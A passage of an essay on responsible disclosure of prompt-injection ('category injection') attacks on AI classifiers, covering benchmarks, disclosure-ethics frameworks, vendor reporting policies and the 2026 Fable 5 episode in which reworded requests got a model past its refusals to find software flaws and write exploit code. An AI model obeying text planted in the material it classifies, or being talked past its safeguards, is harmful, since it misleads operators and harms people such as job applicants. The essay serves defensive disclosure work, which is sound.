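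The grid is somewhat rough. Iyer and colleagues report that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common, but their table lists the same two cells for InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and their taxonomy has no attacks in one of them. A human check of 200 of the model's classifications found 92% of them correct. The collection of papers is also incomplete. It included 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey, although the techniques in the other 18 appeared in the taxonomy through papers that cited them. The researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and stands to gain if customers think existing tests are inadequate. None of this is likely to overturn the broad finding, since anyone can confirm from the benchmarks' documentation that they don't test attacks meant to disrupt a service.

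Publishing a name for an attack doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The most frequently cited attack, a jailbreak known as GCG, appears under 29 names in 376 papers. Some of those names are probably variant spellings of the same abbreviation, but a search for any one could still miss relevant work. Conversely, 60 of the taxonomy's types each contain at least ten techniques, and the largest contains 126. A developer who reported testing against that type might have tried only one technique.

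Prompt injection is better covered than most attacks. It appears in 192 of the papers, and the two benchmarks for agents contain 1,683 test cases between them. These public tests are a benefit of publication, because outside researchers could hardly have built them for a secret attack. But they cover agents that an attacker tricks into misusing tools or leaking data. The attack that Preamble reported in May 2022 changed a label, which doesn't fit well into any row of the grid, because "World news" isn't harmful output and the model doesn't take any action when it returns the label. A developer could run all six benchmarks and still learn very little about whether inserted text can move a football report to the wrong section.

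## Weighing the harm against the benefit

Publishing an attack can help both attackers and defenders, so whoever finds it needs a way to compare the two effects. Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, proposed one and announced it in a mailing list post, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004). He started from two clichés that give opposite advice. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers and spies say "loose lips sink ships".

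### When disclosure helps security

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises Swire's article. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four situations:

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

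An army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and get little useful advice from outsiders. Programmers who publish their code let outsiders look for mistakes that attackers might well have found anyway. Publishing a street map does little harm or good because everyone already has one. Sharing information about threats is harder to judge because it can help both attackers and defenders a lot, so people often share it only with a restricted group, such as the security teams of one industry.

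Swire thinks secrecy works best against a first attack. Soldiers who walk into a hidden minefield don't get to try again, but a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each failure. Attackers can test category injection just as easily, so keeping it secret gives less protection than keeping a minefield secret.

People who favour disclosure tend to assume that it helps attackers little, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to others. Swire notes that any of these assumptions can fail. For category injection, the first fails if the paper includes a prompt that works, and four years of work on prompt injection give little reason to expect the second to hold. The third seems more likely to hold. Swire found that disclosure is most useful when a product has many users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order them to act. This describes the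 operators of AI classifiers well, since nobody has a list of them.

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to the comparison with physical security. He said people can tell if someone has stolen their chair but may not know if someone has hacked their computer. A wrong label is just as easy to miss, so if whoever finds the attack doesn't publish it, operators may not learn about it even after attackers have used it on them.

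### Why software may be the wrong comparison

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers have borrowed too many of their ideas about publication from computer security. Their main example is GPT-2, a model that writes text. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on that field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who replicated the model and published their version, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

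A month makes sense for a software flaw, because programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in other fields are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in every building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method.

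Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be more like the locks. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update will change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases where AI research could be misused. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so worse security alone doesn't settle whether to publish.

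Shevlane and Dafoe's argument only partly fits category injection. They are mainly concerned with people who use AI to deceive other people, whereas category injection targets the AI model itself. A developer can update a hosted model for every customer at once, so spreading a fix would be much easier than changing locks, but nobody has a complete fix. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or could be removed by a superficial change, and for now this one looks fundamental.

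The other factors in their framework point in different directions:

| Factor | For a category-injection attack |
|---|---|
| Would attackers learn of it anyway? | Often, if it is easy to find by experimenting |
| Could they use what the finder publishes? | Yes, with little skill if it includes a working prompt |
| Would defenders learn of it anyway? | Developers might, but many operators probably wouldn't |
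| Would more people work on a defence? | Probably, because researchers can test the attack themselves |
| Is there an effective defence? | Only partial ones |
| Can defenders adopt it cheaply? | A developer can update one model, but each operator has to change its own program |

Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publication is most useful to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. An explanation without code mostly helps skilled people. A prompt that anyone can paste into a résumé also helps people with almost no skill, and there are far more of them. If the attack took an unusual insight to find, even experts gain from reading about it.

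Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publishing an attack does little harm if other researchers will soon publish it anyway. Every finder could use that argument, and nobody would ever hold anything back. They think the finder should ask what the whole field should do in such a case. How likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves still matters, because a rule for researchers has no effect on criminals.

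### A rough estimate

The framework doesn't include a way to combine these factors, but a simple sum can at least show which matter most. The sum is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose attackers alter 100 decisions a month using a certain attack, and a defence that stops it will arrive in 24 months. If nobody publishes, attackers will alter 2,400 decisions. Publication could change three things:

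- **A** is the factor by which publication multiplies attacks. If attacks triple, A is 3.
- **E** is the share of exposure that people avoid because they know about the attack. If operators take the model out of half of the decisions that attackers could alter, E is 0.5.
- **D** is the time to a defence with publication, divided by the time without it. If a defence arrives in 6 months instead of 24, D is 0.25.

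Publication multiplies the expected harm by A × (1 − E) × D, so it reduces the harm if the product is below 1. Here are three cases:

| What happens | A | E | D | Decisions altered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details bring a defence in 6 months | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 1,800 | 0.75 |
| Full details bring no earlier defence, but operators avoid half the exposure | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 3,600 | 1.5 |
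| A name and a warning bring no earlier defence | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1,872 | 0.78 |

If publication brings a defence much sooner, it can reduce the total harm even though attacks triple and nobody reduces their exposure in the meantime. This is roughly how disclosure works for ordinary software. Without an earlier defence, publishing full details does more harm than good in this example, even though it halves exposure. The warning reduces exposure slightly less than full details would, but it does more good than harm because it attracts far fewer attackers.

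If no defence is coming, the finder can compare the harm over any fixed period, such as two years, and D is 1. Any benefit must then come from avoidance. If attacks double, people have to avoid more than half the exposure for publication to reduce the harm. That threshold rises to two-thirds if attacks triple and nine-tenths if they increase tenfold, but it is only about 23% if attacks rise by 30%.

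A hypothetical in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* shows the same thing in months of exposure. Kohno, Acar and Loh imagine a flaw in a product that holds the retirement savings of ten million people, who can't move their money elsewhere. If nobody publishes the flaw, attackers will find it and start using it after a year, but publication would let them start after three months. The company needs six months to write a patch, and each month of attacks affects 15% of users.

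If the company acts on private reports, telling it first means the patch is ready before attacks begin, whereas publishing immediately would expose users for three months and affect 4.5 million people. But if the company ignores private reports and starts work only under public pressure, publishing does less harm. It still exposes users for three months, but a private report leaves them exposed for six, from month 13 to month 18, and affects 9 million.

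If no patch were possible, which isn't one of the paper's scenarios, users would be exposed for 21 months of a two-year period with publication and 12 months without it. Publishing would only make the attacks start earlier, because users could neither get a repair nor leave. An operator with a vulnerable classifier, by contrast, can usually stop using it for serious decisions.

A finder who expects publication to help people avoid an attack should therefore be able to say who would change their behaviour, and how. Papers often justify publication on other grounds. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computers. It found that 72% mentioned the shortage of professional security testers or making security testing available to more people, while 15% mentioned preparing defenders. Wider access to testing and better-prepared defenders may be real benefits,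 but neither shows that anyone could avoid an attack that has no fix.

*False Prophets* (2026) gives a more specific reason. It describes failures in world models, which an AI agent could use to simulate its surroundings before acting. According to the paper, no publicly available agent was known to rely on a world model, so designers could still plan for the failures before releasing such agents. The paper also withholds examples of complete attacks, so attackers would have to find a suitable failure and build an attack on a particular system themselves. Designers can avoid a failure more easily before they build the product. Category injection will usually be harder to avoid because companies already use classifiers for many decisions.

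Critics noticed early on that Swire's model treated disclosure as all or nothing. David Byrden complained in a forwarded email, *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* (Farber, 2004), that supporters of disclosure don't recommend disclosing everything. Shevlane and Dafoe would have the finder compare several versions of a disclosure, from basic results to easy-to-use tools. Some evidence suggests that the choice matters for ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks began sooner and spread faster and further after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

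Withholding details also has a drawback. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) argues that attackers will always make time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are short of time and need working code. If so, full details might raise E or reduce D by more than the example assumes. It also advises researchers who decide against releasing code to ask whether they should publish at all. The sum shows that the answer can be yes, since a warning can help operators avoid the risk even if they never see the prompt.

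Publishing prompts can also make them less useful to defenders. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that the more prompts are public, the harder it is to show that a model wasn't trained on them. A model might then do well on the published examples and still fail on new ones.

### How easily the answer changes

The products look more certain than they are, because modest changes in the inputs reverse the answer:

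| Case | Change | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details, earlier defence | The defence takes 9 months instead of 6 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Full details, no earlier defence | Operators avoid 70% of the exposure instead of 50% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Name and warning | Attacks rise by 70% instead of 30% | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Name and warning | Operators avoid 20% of the exposure instead of 40% | 0.78 | 1.04 |

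Nobody can estimate these inputs accurately enough to rule out such changes. The available evidence comes mostly from ordinary software and doesn't measure avoidance. In Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Adam Shostack doubted that anyone could easily estimate even what attackers learn from an attack. He worried particularly about underestimates, such as assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed in the comments that the estimate is often hard. He added that if attackers need only enough information to get started, they are probably closer to having it already, so there is less reason to keep quiet.

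The most likely outcome can also be a bad guide to the average. Suppose a warning has a 95% chance of raising attacks by 10% and a 5% chance of starting a craze that multiplies them by 20. With 40% avoidance, the product will probably be 0.66, so the warning reduces the harm in 19 cases out of 20. But the average A is about 2, which makes the average product 1.23, so the finder would be wrong to publish on this estimate. The average product would be lower if a craze also alarmed operators into avoiding more.

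Optimism about when a defence will arrive causes a similar problem. In the case where full details bring a defence in 6 months, suppose the defence might instead take the full 24. The finder would have to be about 89% sure of the earlier date for publication to reduce the expected harm. Few people could honestly be that sure about a class of attacks that has resisted fixes for years.

The sum also assumes that a defence ends the attacks, but the defences against category injection are partial. Suppose publishing full details leads to a defence after 6 months that stops 90% of attacks, and the same defence would take 24 months without publication. Over the first two years, attackers alter 2,340 decisions with publication and 2,400 without it, so publication does slightly less harm. But if the published attack stays three times as common, the totals after four years are 3,060 and 2,640, so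 publication looks worse only because the finder counted over a longer period.

If another researcher will publish in four months anyway, the finder's choice matters less. In the case with full details and no earlier defence, attackers would alter 3,600 decisions if the finder published now and 3,400 if the other researcher published later. Publishing first would add only about 6% to the harm, but Shevlane and Dafoe don't want researchers to use that as an excuse. Someone deciding only about this paper should probably take the later publication into account, but someone choosing a rule for all researchers should not, because the other researcher would be following the same rule.

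With inputs this uncertain, I would trust the comparison between a warning and full details more than either product. A ready-made prompt will presumably attract more attackers than a short description, but it is harder to say how many either will attract. The finder can also start by trying to improve the inputs that would change the decision. For example, asking ten operators whether they would act on a warning would take little effort and give at least some idea of E.

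### Who bears the harm

The total number of attacks can fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose 60 of the 100 monthly attacks hit large companies and 40 hit small ones. After a warning, attacks rise by 30%, the large companies avoid two-thirds of their exposure, and the small ones never hear about it. Attacks on large companies fall from 60 to 26, while attacks on small ones rise from 40 to 52. The total is 78, the same improvement as in the table, but the small companies are worse off than if the finder had said nothing.

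The sum also counts every altered decision equally, so a misfiled football report matters as much as a dangerous request that a safeguard labels harmless. A finder could give serious decisions more weight, but then a very rare and very severe outcome would dominate the result, and its probability would be mostly guesswork. It may be better to consider uses of the attack that could cause severe harm separately, and ask whether publication would make any of them much more likely.

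Avoidance also has drawbacks, which the sum leaves out by counting all avoidance as a gain. An employer that stops using a screening program might take longer to reply to applicants, and a site that switches off a filter might let more abuse through.

Kohno, Acar and Loh's main example of a flaw that nobody can patch involves this harm. A company made a wireless medical implant that extends a patient's life by ten years on average, then went bankrupt. About 85,000 people in the United States have the implant, and doctors are still implanting the remaining stock. Researchers then find a flaw in its software. Kohno, Acar and Loh assume that nobody will ever exploit the flaw, even if it becomes public, and that the medical industry has nothing new to learn from it. Telling only doctors isn't an option, because the news would leak.

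Kohno and colleagues compare two ways of deciding whether to publish. In consequentialist ethics, whether an action is right depends on its results. If the researchers publish, some patients will refuse or remove the implant and die earlier, and others will live in fear of an attack that will never come. Silence has better results, so the researchers should say nothing. Duty-based ethics, which the paper takes mainly from Immanuel Kant, is about what people owe each other. Patients have a right to informed consent about what is in their bodies, so the researchers should tell them, even though most would have preferred not to know.

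Calculating expected harm can't help with this choice, because there are no attacks to count. Real cases are more complicated. If publication would lead to attacks on more implants, the duty-based argument would also have to take those patients' rights into account. In practice, the researchers could consult the US medical regulator and work with doctors on a less alarming message.

Consequentialist and consent-based approaches conflict less often over category injection, because the finder can publish a warning without the attack prompt. A job applicant has a reasonable claim to know that inserted text can influence the program judging the application, but doesn't need the text itself. A warning could meet much of the duty to inform people while attracting fewer attackers than full details would. The conflict returns if the warning alone lets many people work out the attack. A consequentialist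 might then keep quiet, while someone who puts consent first might still warn applicants who never agreed to the risk.

Consent is a particular problem because people seldom choose the classifier that judges them. An employer can stop using the program, but an honest applicant who loses an interview to someone who hid text in a résumé has no such choice, and may not even know that a program was involved. Anyone who considers only the developer and its customers will miss the harm to these applicants.

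Kohno and colleagues suggest a procedure they call ethics modelling. The researcher lists everyone the decision could affect and what each of them could lose. For every option, the researcher then writes down the benefits and harms to each person and the rights that option would respect or violate, both with and without attackers. This takes longer than multiplying three numbers, but it shows whose losses the total hides.

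Kohno and colleagues also warn against choosing an outcome first and then finding an ethical framework to justify it. A finder who wants to publish can bias the sum in the same way by assuming a little more avoidance. The finder may want credit for a new attack, and a developer may want to avoid embarrassment. Swire's later work, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates an owner's security reasons for secrecy from its commercial ones. Kohno and colleagues advise decision-makers to state their own interests explicitly. A finder could do that, and write down the estimates of A, E and D, before calculating the result.

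## Whom to tell before publishing

A finder who expects a warning to do more good than harm still has to decide whom to tell first. If a bug affects only one product, the obvious choice is its maker. But a category-injection attack can affect models from several developers, products that other companies have built on those models, and people who have never heard of the models or the products. The finder therefore needs a list of those affected, a way to reach each of them, and a plan for those who don't answer.

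### Who is affected

The finder should tell the developers of every system the attack worked on. The finder should also tell the developers of similar models, making clear that the attack is untested there. If a model is open, its developer can release a better version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded, so the finder should also tell the companies that host those copies, which can at least warn their customers.

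The list may include organisations other than developers. Before publishing *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the researchers told the affected model providers, Microsoft, and Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. They had found personal details and passwords in public datasets, and the platforms hosting them could help protect the people affected.

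Operators are harder to list. A newspaper may have bought its sorting program from a company that uses someone else's model, and perhaps neither discloses whose. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) recommends that companies selling such products either forward reports to the model's developer or say which model they use. Until they do, a finder can only ask them which model it is. It makes sense to tell a few operators for whom a wrong label would be most serious, such as those that screen job applications, and let the rest learn of the attack when the paper is published, because telling hundreds of them privately would almost certainly lead to a leak.

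### What vendors say they accept

The next step is to find out where each company takes reports and whether it accepts this kind. Piao and colleagues looked for published policies from 264 AI vendors, drawn from the market-research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. For each vendor, they searched a database of standard contact files, the main platforms for reward programmes, and the web. They found 168 policies or contact pages, compared their contents, and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

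They sorted the vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | Position on AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Explains how to report at least some of them |
| Silent | 115 | Takes security reports but has no AI policy of its own |
| Restrictive | 103 | Has no reporting channel (96) or refuses AI reports (7) |

Only nine members of the proactive group actively encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29 just add AI products or attacks to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI, send people to a separate form or email address and pay no rewards for reports made there.

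Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. The policy of Cursor, an AI coding tool, didn't mention them, but the company had fixed some that involved prompt injection. For 49 such vendors, the platform that runs their programme had added a way to report AI flaws, though the vendors hadn't said whether they would accept these reports.

How a finder describes the attack may affect whether a vendor accepts it. These are the numbers of policies that explicitly accept or exclude some relevant kinds of flaw:

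| Kind of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Only ten policies accept prompt injection and four exclude it, while the other 250 vendors say nothing about it. But vendors most consistently accepted flaws that they defined by what an attacker could do to the system. A report that a freelancer can send a news alert without an editor's approval is therefore more likely to qualify than a report that a model sometimes mislabels football. Both reports could describe the same attack, but the recipient can also see from the first why it matters.

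The finder can also prepare for the reasons vendors give for exclusion. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said it couldn't be reproduced. Repeating the tests and reporting the success rate would answer the last objection. Two vendors said they couldn't patch such flaws. The finder can't rebut that when an attack class has no complete defence, but can point out that a partial defence would help.

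Piao and colleagues read policies but didn't send test reports, so their study can't show how vendors respond in practice. They also couldn't see the rules of private programmes. A vendor's profile is a poor guide to how it treats any particular attack. Google, for example, is among the nine most supportive vendors but excludes jailbreaks.

### Terms at the largest developers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that many developers have no official route for reporting jailbreaks, and that existing programmes usually impose very broad confidentiality agreements. They also object that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, using rules outsiders can't see.

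Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave both have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and had a bad experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release, and the changes the two propose would probably increase demand for such work. But FAR.AI also depends on good relations with developers, which gives Gleave a reason to keep quiet. His complaint that developers dispute the severity of findings and don't promise to act on them is therefore more credible.

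This is how they described the routes for jailbreak reports in August 2026:

| Developer | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reward programme for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Acceptance onto the programme and a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | A similar programme for the same weapons | The same |
| Anthropic | Programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement and no payment |
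| Google DeepMind | Buttons inside the product | No promise of action |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | None stated |
| SpaceXAI | A safety email address | None stated |

A category-injection attack is usually not a jailbreak, so these terms may not apply to it. The same companies often run separate programmes for security flaws, which may accept it as prompt injection. The rules also change often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes in the policies they tracked, and Anthropic's open programme is newer than their study. The finder should read each company's policy on the day of sending and save a copy, in case the policy changes before a dispute arises.

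Confidentiality agreements are the greatest danger for someone reporting an attack class. Anthropic forbids participants in its weapons programme to discuss jailbreaks elsewhere without its consent, even after they are resolved, and OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it's unclear whether someone who has signed may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Someone who reported a category-injection attack under such terms might lose the right to warn everyone else on the list. It would usually be better to give up the reward and report outside the programme.

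Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that there is a fair argument for some confidentiality, since publishing a jailbreak that gives instructions for a weapon could cause serious harm before the developer can block it. They would let agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but still allow reports to governments and other affected developers, and a general account after a fix or a set period. Those terms would also suit a category-injection attack, provided the period ends whether or not there is a fix.

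Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme. Its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, gives two reasons: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". Google has also said that preventing them takes long-term efforts across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

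Khan and P's experiments suggest that each side is partly right, because retraining Laya on a few kinds of attack protected it against some new kinds but not others. Reports that could lead to a partial repair are worth accepting even if a complete one is a long way off. Google's first reason doesn't apply to most category injection, because one person writes the text and the wrong label affects others.

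Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some developers ignore reports for fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars pointed out in 2024 that a written record that a company knew about a danger could help someone it harmed prove negligence. Nobody has shown that this fear is why any particular developer didn't reply, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the cause was fear or a badly organised inbox.

### What to send

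The first message should be short. It can state which models are affected, what an attacker could change, how often the attack succeeds, and when the finder intends to publish. It doesn't need a working prompt, because the finder may not know who reads the inbox. Full details can follow once the recipient offers a private channel.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes how its researchers contacted the creators of KV-Cloak, a published privacy defence for language models, after finding a weakness in it. They used email and the code-sharing site GitHub, where the creators had not been accepting private reports. The creators turned on private reporting and asked for a detailed report.

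Vendors need more detail than a model's name. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers want to know the exact version, how the finder reached the model, and where the finder was, because the law differs between countries. Someone might use Claude through Anthropic's website, through an API, or inside another company's product, and the attack might succeed in only one of them. Most of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

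Only two of the 12 forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients said this was critical for deciding what to deal with first, so the finder should include it even when the form doesn't ask. Some vendors also want a proposed remedy, and some require reporters to say whether they used AI to write the report.

The report should list the other organisations receiving it, unless one of them objects. A developer that knows its competitors have the same report can't assume the problem will stay private if it does nothing. It may also contact them about a joint defence.

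### Keeping a record and planning for silence

A dated record of every message protects the finder if a company later says that nobody told it. It also shows what kind of response the finder received. An automatic receipt proves only that the address works, and a polite reply from an employee doesn't prove that anyone has reproduced the attack. The record for *When Shuffling Fails* shows that the researchers sent their report on 3 November 2026, and that on 17 November KV-Cloak's creators confirmed the weakness and offered to coordinate the publication date.

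*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), a September paper about a jailbreak, gives a less satisfactory record of disclosure. The researchers sent their report to someone at Anthropic, who assured them that the responsible teams had it. The report recommended a particular restriction, and on 9 June Anthropic released its first model with that restriction. The researchers would like to think they played a part, but they don't know. By 5 June they had also noticed that a Google model was giving less harmful detail than before, and they don't know why.

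At least one recipient answered the researchers. But neither improvement came with an explanation of whether their report had worked, so they couldn't tell other developers which remedy was worth copying. A finder can reduce this problem by asking each recipient a few specific questions, such as whether it has reproduced the attack. Repeating the same test every few weeks will also at least show when a model's behaviour changes.

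Reporting a weakness again sometimes helps. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* relies on a weakness that another researcher, Green, had reported to the model providers in May 2026. According to Green, they didn't accept that it had any security implications. A later team sent them a fuller report with evidence from public datasets. All the providers acknowledged it, and afterwards the same attacks no longer worked for that team. The second report may have succeeded because it demonstrated harm, although the providers might also have been working on the problem since the first.

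Other reports get no substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

The finder should therefore decide what to do about silence before sending anything, when it is easier to be fair. Here is one possible plan:

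| When | What the finder does |
|---|---|
| First day | Sends the short report to every developer on the list and to CERT/CC, with a planned publication date |
| After one week | Tries a second route for anyone who hasn't replied |
| After two weeks | Asks CERT/CC and researchers with contacts at the silent companies to find a named person |
| One week before the date | Tells everyone what will be public, and asks for factual corrections |
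| On the date | Publishes without waiting for those who never answered |

The early dates are a matter of taste, and the embargoes already common in computer security are a reasonable guide to the last date. Most importantly, a recipient shouldn't be able to postpone publication by not replying. A recipient that replies and asks for more time should say how it will use the time, for example to add a check to a product by a particular week.

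### Reporting to a government: the Claude Fable 5 affair

Researchers can also tell governments, which can warn operators that researchers can't reach and can force a developer to act. A report about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reached the US government in June 2026, and within about a day the government ordered restrictions that led the company to switch the model off. The report concerned a jailbreak, but what followed is relevant to anyone considering telling a government about an AI flaw.

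Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping attackers break into computers. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners. That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 on software with known or deliberately planted flaws. They found that after the model refused to look for flaws, rewording the request could get it to identify them. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

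Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the most advanced models, including other companies'. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

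The accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without offering details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including foreign staff at Anthropic, could use the models. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

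The administration gave more than one reason. Lutnick wrote in his letter that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a post reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. Sacks thought that a bypass that let people use a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

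Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their conversations.

Anthropic accepted that the finding existed but disputed almost everything else about it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, said the technique had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The company argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing anything.

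An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, so it isn't clear whether the tests were Amazon's idea.

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. She told a reporter from The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denied that the finding was a bypass. Defenders need a model to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and she argued that nobody could remove that ability without making the model worse for them.

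More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. Most of them had not read the report, as Moussouris pointed out, so their support is better evidence of how useful they found the models than of what Amazon had discovered. The choice of Moussouris as reviewer may also have made matters worse. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

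Lawyers also questioned whether the export rules applied. Most people use such a model over the internet, and export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access. The Commerce Department had never used this power before. A congressional letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), called the move a significant new use of export law that raised important questions for other AI companies.

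Whether this was a jailbreak depends partly on how the word is defined. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same thing when the researchers asked differently, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) itself describes the finding as a way to bypass the safeguards. It explains that the company had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and that the method unlocked only some of the harmless ones. It is more useful to ask how much the method helped an attacker. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration code. That is strong evidence that the method added little, though Anthropic chose and ran the tests.

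The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, so Moussouris was right about that drawback, even if she was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the technique.

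According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed, in return for the lifting of restrictions, to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and later models, and report malicious activity. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to give it early access to new models and their safeguards. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

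Along with the restoration, Anthropic announced a reporting programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise this open programme, which lets anyone submit a jailbreak, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing a date with Anthropic. They think Anthropic created it because of government pressure, since the company kept its strict agreement for jailbreaks concerning weapons. The timing supports this view, but a company could also have good reasons to be more secretive about biological weapons than about hacking.

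Few researchers have direct access to the Treasury Secretary, so someone who finds a category-injection attack is unlikely to set off anything similar. But the affair shows that a government may act on its own judgement of a report before the technical argument is over, and that the finder can't take the report back. It would be sensible to state the limits of the finding in the first paragraph, including whether other models have the same weakness, and to send the developer and the government the same text. A technical agency that already handles vulnerability reports is a better first contact than a politician, because its staff can test the claim and are more likely to know what an operator should do about it.

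Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government in future. Companies could also become less open with each other. If Anthropic's partners now hesitate to test its models, or Anthropic hesitates to let them, fewer people will be looking for flaws before attackers find them.

### Who can handle a class with no single owner

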